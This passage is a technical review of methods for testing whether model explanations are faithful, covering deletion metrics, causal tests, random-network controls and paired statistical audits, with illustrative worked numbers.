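A developer who plants a sentence that determines the label knows the correct rationale in advance, but nobody knows it for ordinary documents, and two tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example from SST, in which four methods scored the words of "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" for the same classifier. LIME's scores ranked last of the four on sufficiency but first on the share of top-scoring words that one must delete before the label changes.

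### Telling real explanations from random ones

To find out which tests to trust, Chan, Kong and Liang measured how often each one scores a real explanation above a random one, a share they call diagnosticity. For each of three datasets and two classifiers, they built 8,000 pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair came from an established method, such as LIME or gradients, and the other gave every word a random score. The table gives averages over the datasets.

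| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, simpler network | Model calls per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Does the probability rise as important words return? | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Do word scores match the effect of deleting each word? | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
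| Does deleting the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Guessing would score 50% if there were no ties. Scores on the last test are far lower because deleting one word seldom changes the label, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Label changes are therefore too coarse for comparing explanations of a single text, although they are useful when counted over many texts.

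Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best and took little computation, and the paper recommends them. But comprehensiveness failed to score the real explanation higher in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these results may be correct, because an established method can do worse than chance on a particular text. The comparison also favors tests that delete words, since two of the six method variants that supplied the real explanations also delete words. And telling a real explanation from random scores is easier than what a developer usually has to do, which is choose between two rationales that both look reasonable.

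### Changing the model's reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set a harder problem. They make two altered versions of a language model by stating false facts in its prompt. One version treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version, so a good test applied to that version should score it above "she is a lawyer".

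Seven tests of written explanations were checked on four tasks, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion. No test scored significantly better than guessing (0.50) on every task with both models. The table shows four tests that alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer. An explanation passes the first three if the answer changes, and the last if the answer stays the same.

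| Change to the written reasoning | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

Rewording was the most reliable test. It scored above 0.50 on all four tasks with both models, but its advantage over guessing was small and was significant in only five of the eight cases. On fact-checking, replacing the reasoning with dots scored highest of the four tests with one model and lowest with the other. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that reasoning cut off mid-sentence is an unfamiliar input. The same objection applies to shortened documents.

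Their answer key has faults too. To check the alterations, they measured whether each altered model gave a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on a task about analogies, so the scores for that task mean little. The study also covers free-text explanations rather than selected sentences, so its results are not direct evidence about deleting sentences from a document.

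Its design would work for sentences, though. A developer could train one model on reviews in which the color of the cinema seats determines the label and the color of the carpet is random, and a second model with the roles reversed. Given a review with red seats and a red carpet, both models would answer "positive". "The cinema had red seats" would be the right rationale for the first model and the wrong one for the second. If a test gave that sentence the same score for both models, the developer should not trust the test on real documents.

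*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly compares whole models. It takes two models ranked for faithfulness by an outside criterion and checks whether several new measures of written reasoning rank them the same way. Some did, but one measure of whether the reasoning was necessary reversed the order.

### Why tests disagree

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of written explanations gave opposite verdicts on 48% of cases from ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Two coin tosses would disagree about as often. The choice of grader also affects the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic graders rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of the same 10,276 pieces of written reasoning as faithful.

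Agreement between tests is also weak evidence, because tests that all remove part of the input can agree due to a shared bias. In *DocXEval* (2026), which covers documents that combine text and images, five tests ranked explanation methods in much the same order, while two others did not correlate with the rest.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the tests give conflicting results mainly because they check different claims. Calling sentences a rationale can mean that the answer depends on them or that they are enough for the answer. In the Joan Crawford biography, "Crawford married four times" was enough but not necessary, so its good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness results were both correct.

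Which claim matters depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the letters in which US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 each, so a letter giving two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor listed in the letter. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

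ContextCite splits the credit in the same way between two sentences that a model needs together.

### Untrained models and random selectors

A rationale can look good for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, it found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) urges a similar check on explanation methods, which is to run the same method on a network with random weights and see whether the method still produces a finding.

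In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers used BERT's internal values to predict whether a film review was favorable. They did far better than chance at every layer, but the same procedure also worked on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained network did significantly better than the copies. Beating chance therefore did not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. This is probably because the words of a review already carry much of its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through a random network.

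To decide whether a result stands out, the paper computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 of them, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper has no experiment on rationales, but the check is easy to adapt. For a post hoc method, the developer randomizes the classifier's weights, runs the method again and compares the selected sentences with the gold rationales. If the rationale F1 is 60 with the trained weights and 55 with random weights, most of the agreement with annotators comes from something other than training, such as a tendency to pick long sentences.

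Deletion scores from an untrained network need more careful interpretation. The network's output still depends on its input, so a good method may correctly find the sentences that affect it. A high comprehensiveness score is therefore not evidence against the method, but it does show that a rationale can score high by being faithful to a network that has learned nothing.

For a select-then-predict model, the most useful comparison is with a random selector that keeps the same number of sentences. The developer trains a new predictor on the randomly selected sentences. If accuracy is 90% with the learned selector and 88% with the random one, the learned selector adds only two points, perhaps because most answers can be predicted from the query alone. Another control is to train the whole system on shuffled labels. If the selector still picks gold sentences, it did not learn to do so from the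 task labels.

Random selectors also reveal tests that a model cannot fail, such as sufficiency for a select-then-predict model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case among methods that score every input feature. One test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and some methods always pass because they define their scores to add up to that change.

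### A small audit

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 documents. Deleting the rationale changes the model's answer in 120 of them (60%), while deleting the same number of random sentences changes it in 20 (10%), a difference of 50 percentage points. All the figures in this audit are invented.

The random sentences also match the rationales in length, because deletion scores can be unfair when the deletions remove different amounts of information (*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, 2026).

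Another 200 documents would give a slightly different result. If the two percentages came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.041

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 8 points. But both deletions used the same documents, and some documents have answers that almost any deletion would change. A paired analysis accounts for this by recording both results for each document.

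| | Random deletion changes the answer | Random deletion does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the rationale changes the answer | 18 | 102 | 120 |
| Deleting the rationale does not | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Only the 104 documents where the two deletions had different effects contribute to the difference, which is (102 − 2)/200. Its standard error is

√(102 + 2 − (102 − 2)²/200) / 200 = 0.037

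so the interval is about plus or minus 7. The improvement is small here, and the conclusion was never in doubt.

Pairing matters more when the difference is small. Suppose deleting method A's rationales changes 120 answers and deleting method B's changes 110, with 108 documents where both change the answer. Treating the samples as independent gives a difference of 5 points, plus or minus 10, which could be due to chance. Pairing them narrows the interval to plus or minus 4. McNemar's test, which Zaman and Srivastava use for such comparisons, uses only the 14 documents where the methods differ, 12 where only method A changed the answer and 2 where only method B did. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

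With 20 random deletions per document, it is worth subtracting the share that changed the answer from the rationale's own result (1 if deleting it changed the answer, 0 if not) and computing the interval from the 200 differences. If several queries use the same document, as in MultiRC, they are not independent, so the developer should estimate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole documents.

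### Training runs and single documents

The interval applies to only one trained model. That is enough for auditing a system already in use, but a claim about a training method also has to hold across random seeds. Suppose five runs give differences of 50, 47, 52, 49 and 8 points. Testing the first run on 2,000 documents would narrow its interval to about plus or minus 2 points but would give no information about the fifth. The mean, about 41, is below four of the results and far above the fifth, so the report should list all five. Such failures do happen in practice, as in the MultiRC run that selected no gold sentences.

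An average over documents can mislead in the same way. Suppose the 200 documents consist of 100 supported claims and 100 refuted ones, and deleting the rationale changes the answer for 95 of the supported claims but only 25 of the refuted ones. The overall figure is still 60%, but a reader can rely on almost every rationale shown with "supported" and on few of those shown with "refuted", where the model may have answered from the claim's wording alone.

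To learn whether the model relied on the rationale in one document, a user has to test that document. The formula for p also works here, with random deletions in place of random networks. In a 12-sentence document with a one-sentence rationale, there are only 11 other sentences to delete, so p can't fall below 1/12, or 0.083, even if deleting the rationale has the largest effect. Longer documents allow 20 random deletions, which lets p fall to 0.048. But a developer who runs this test on 200 documents should expect up to about ten to reach that value by chance, and counting those as evidence of reliance would repeat the multiple-comparisons mistake from the salmon example.

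Some documents have no single correct rationale. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyzes a tiny network in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Either component alone reproduces the network's behavior, so preferring short explanations doesn't help choose between them. The paper recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations. For the Crawford biography, that means reporting that either marriage sentence is enough on its own.

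### Matching each claim to a test

| Claim | Test that supports it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor saw only this | Keep the selected text fixed, rewrite the rest of the document, and compare the predictor's outputs | Any change in the output |
| The content mattered | Change the fact in the selected sentence and its duplicates, and make similar edits to random sentences | The answer changes no more often than after the random edits |
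| The selection did not signal the answer | Score the rationales with an evaluator trained on random selections of the same size | The evaluator is near chance on rationales from which the system's own predictor answers well |
| People find it convincing | Ask people to judge the query from the rationale alone, and from random passages of equal length | People do no better with the rationale than with the random passages |

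Passing a test is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Reading the code can show whether the first claim holds for every document, and a single changed output disproves it. Passing the test for the third claim rules out only arbitrary codes, not a disguised selector like the one Zheng and colleagues describe.

The last test also needs a fair comparison, because people judge better when they see more text. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) matched its random passages to the rationales in total length and in the average number of separate pieces. Without the second match, a rationale in one continuous piece could beat scattered words just because it is easier to read.

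Developers should keep at least one of these tests out of training and tuning, because a search can directly optimize scores such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness (Zhou and Shah, cited in Nnamdi et al.).
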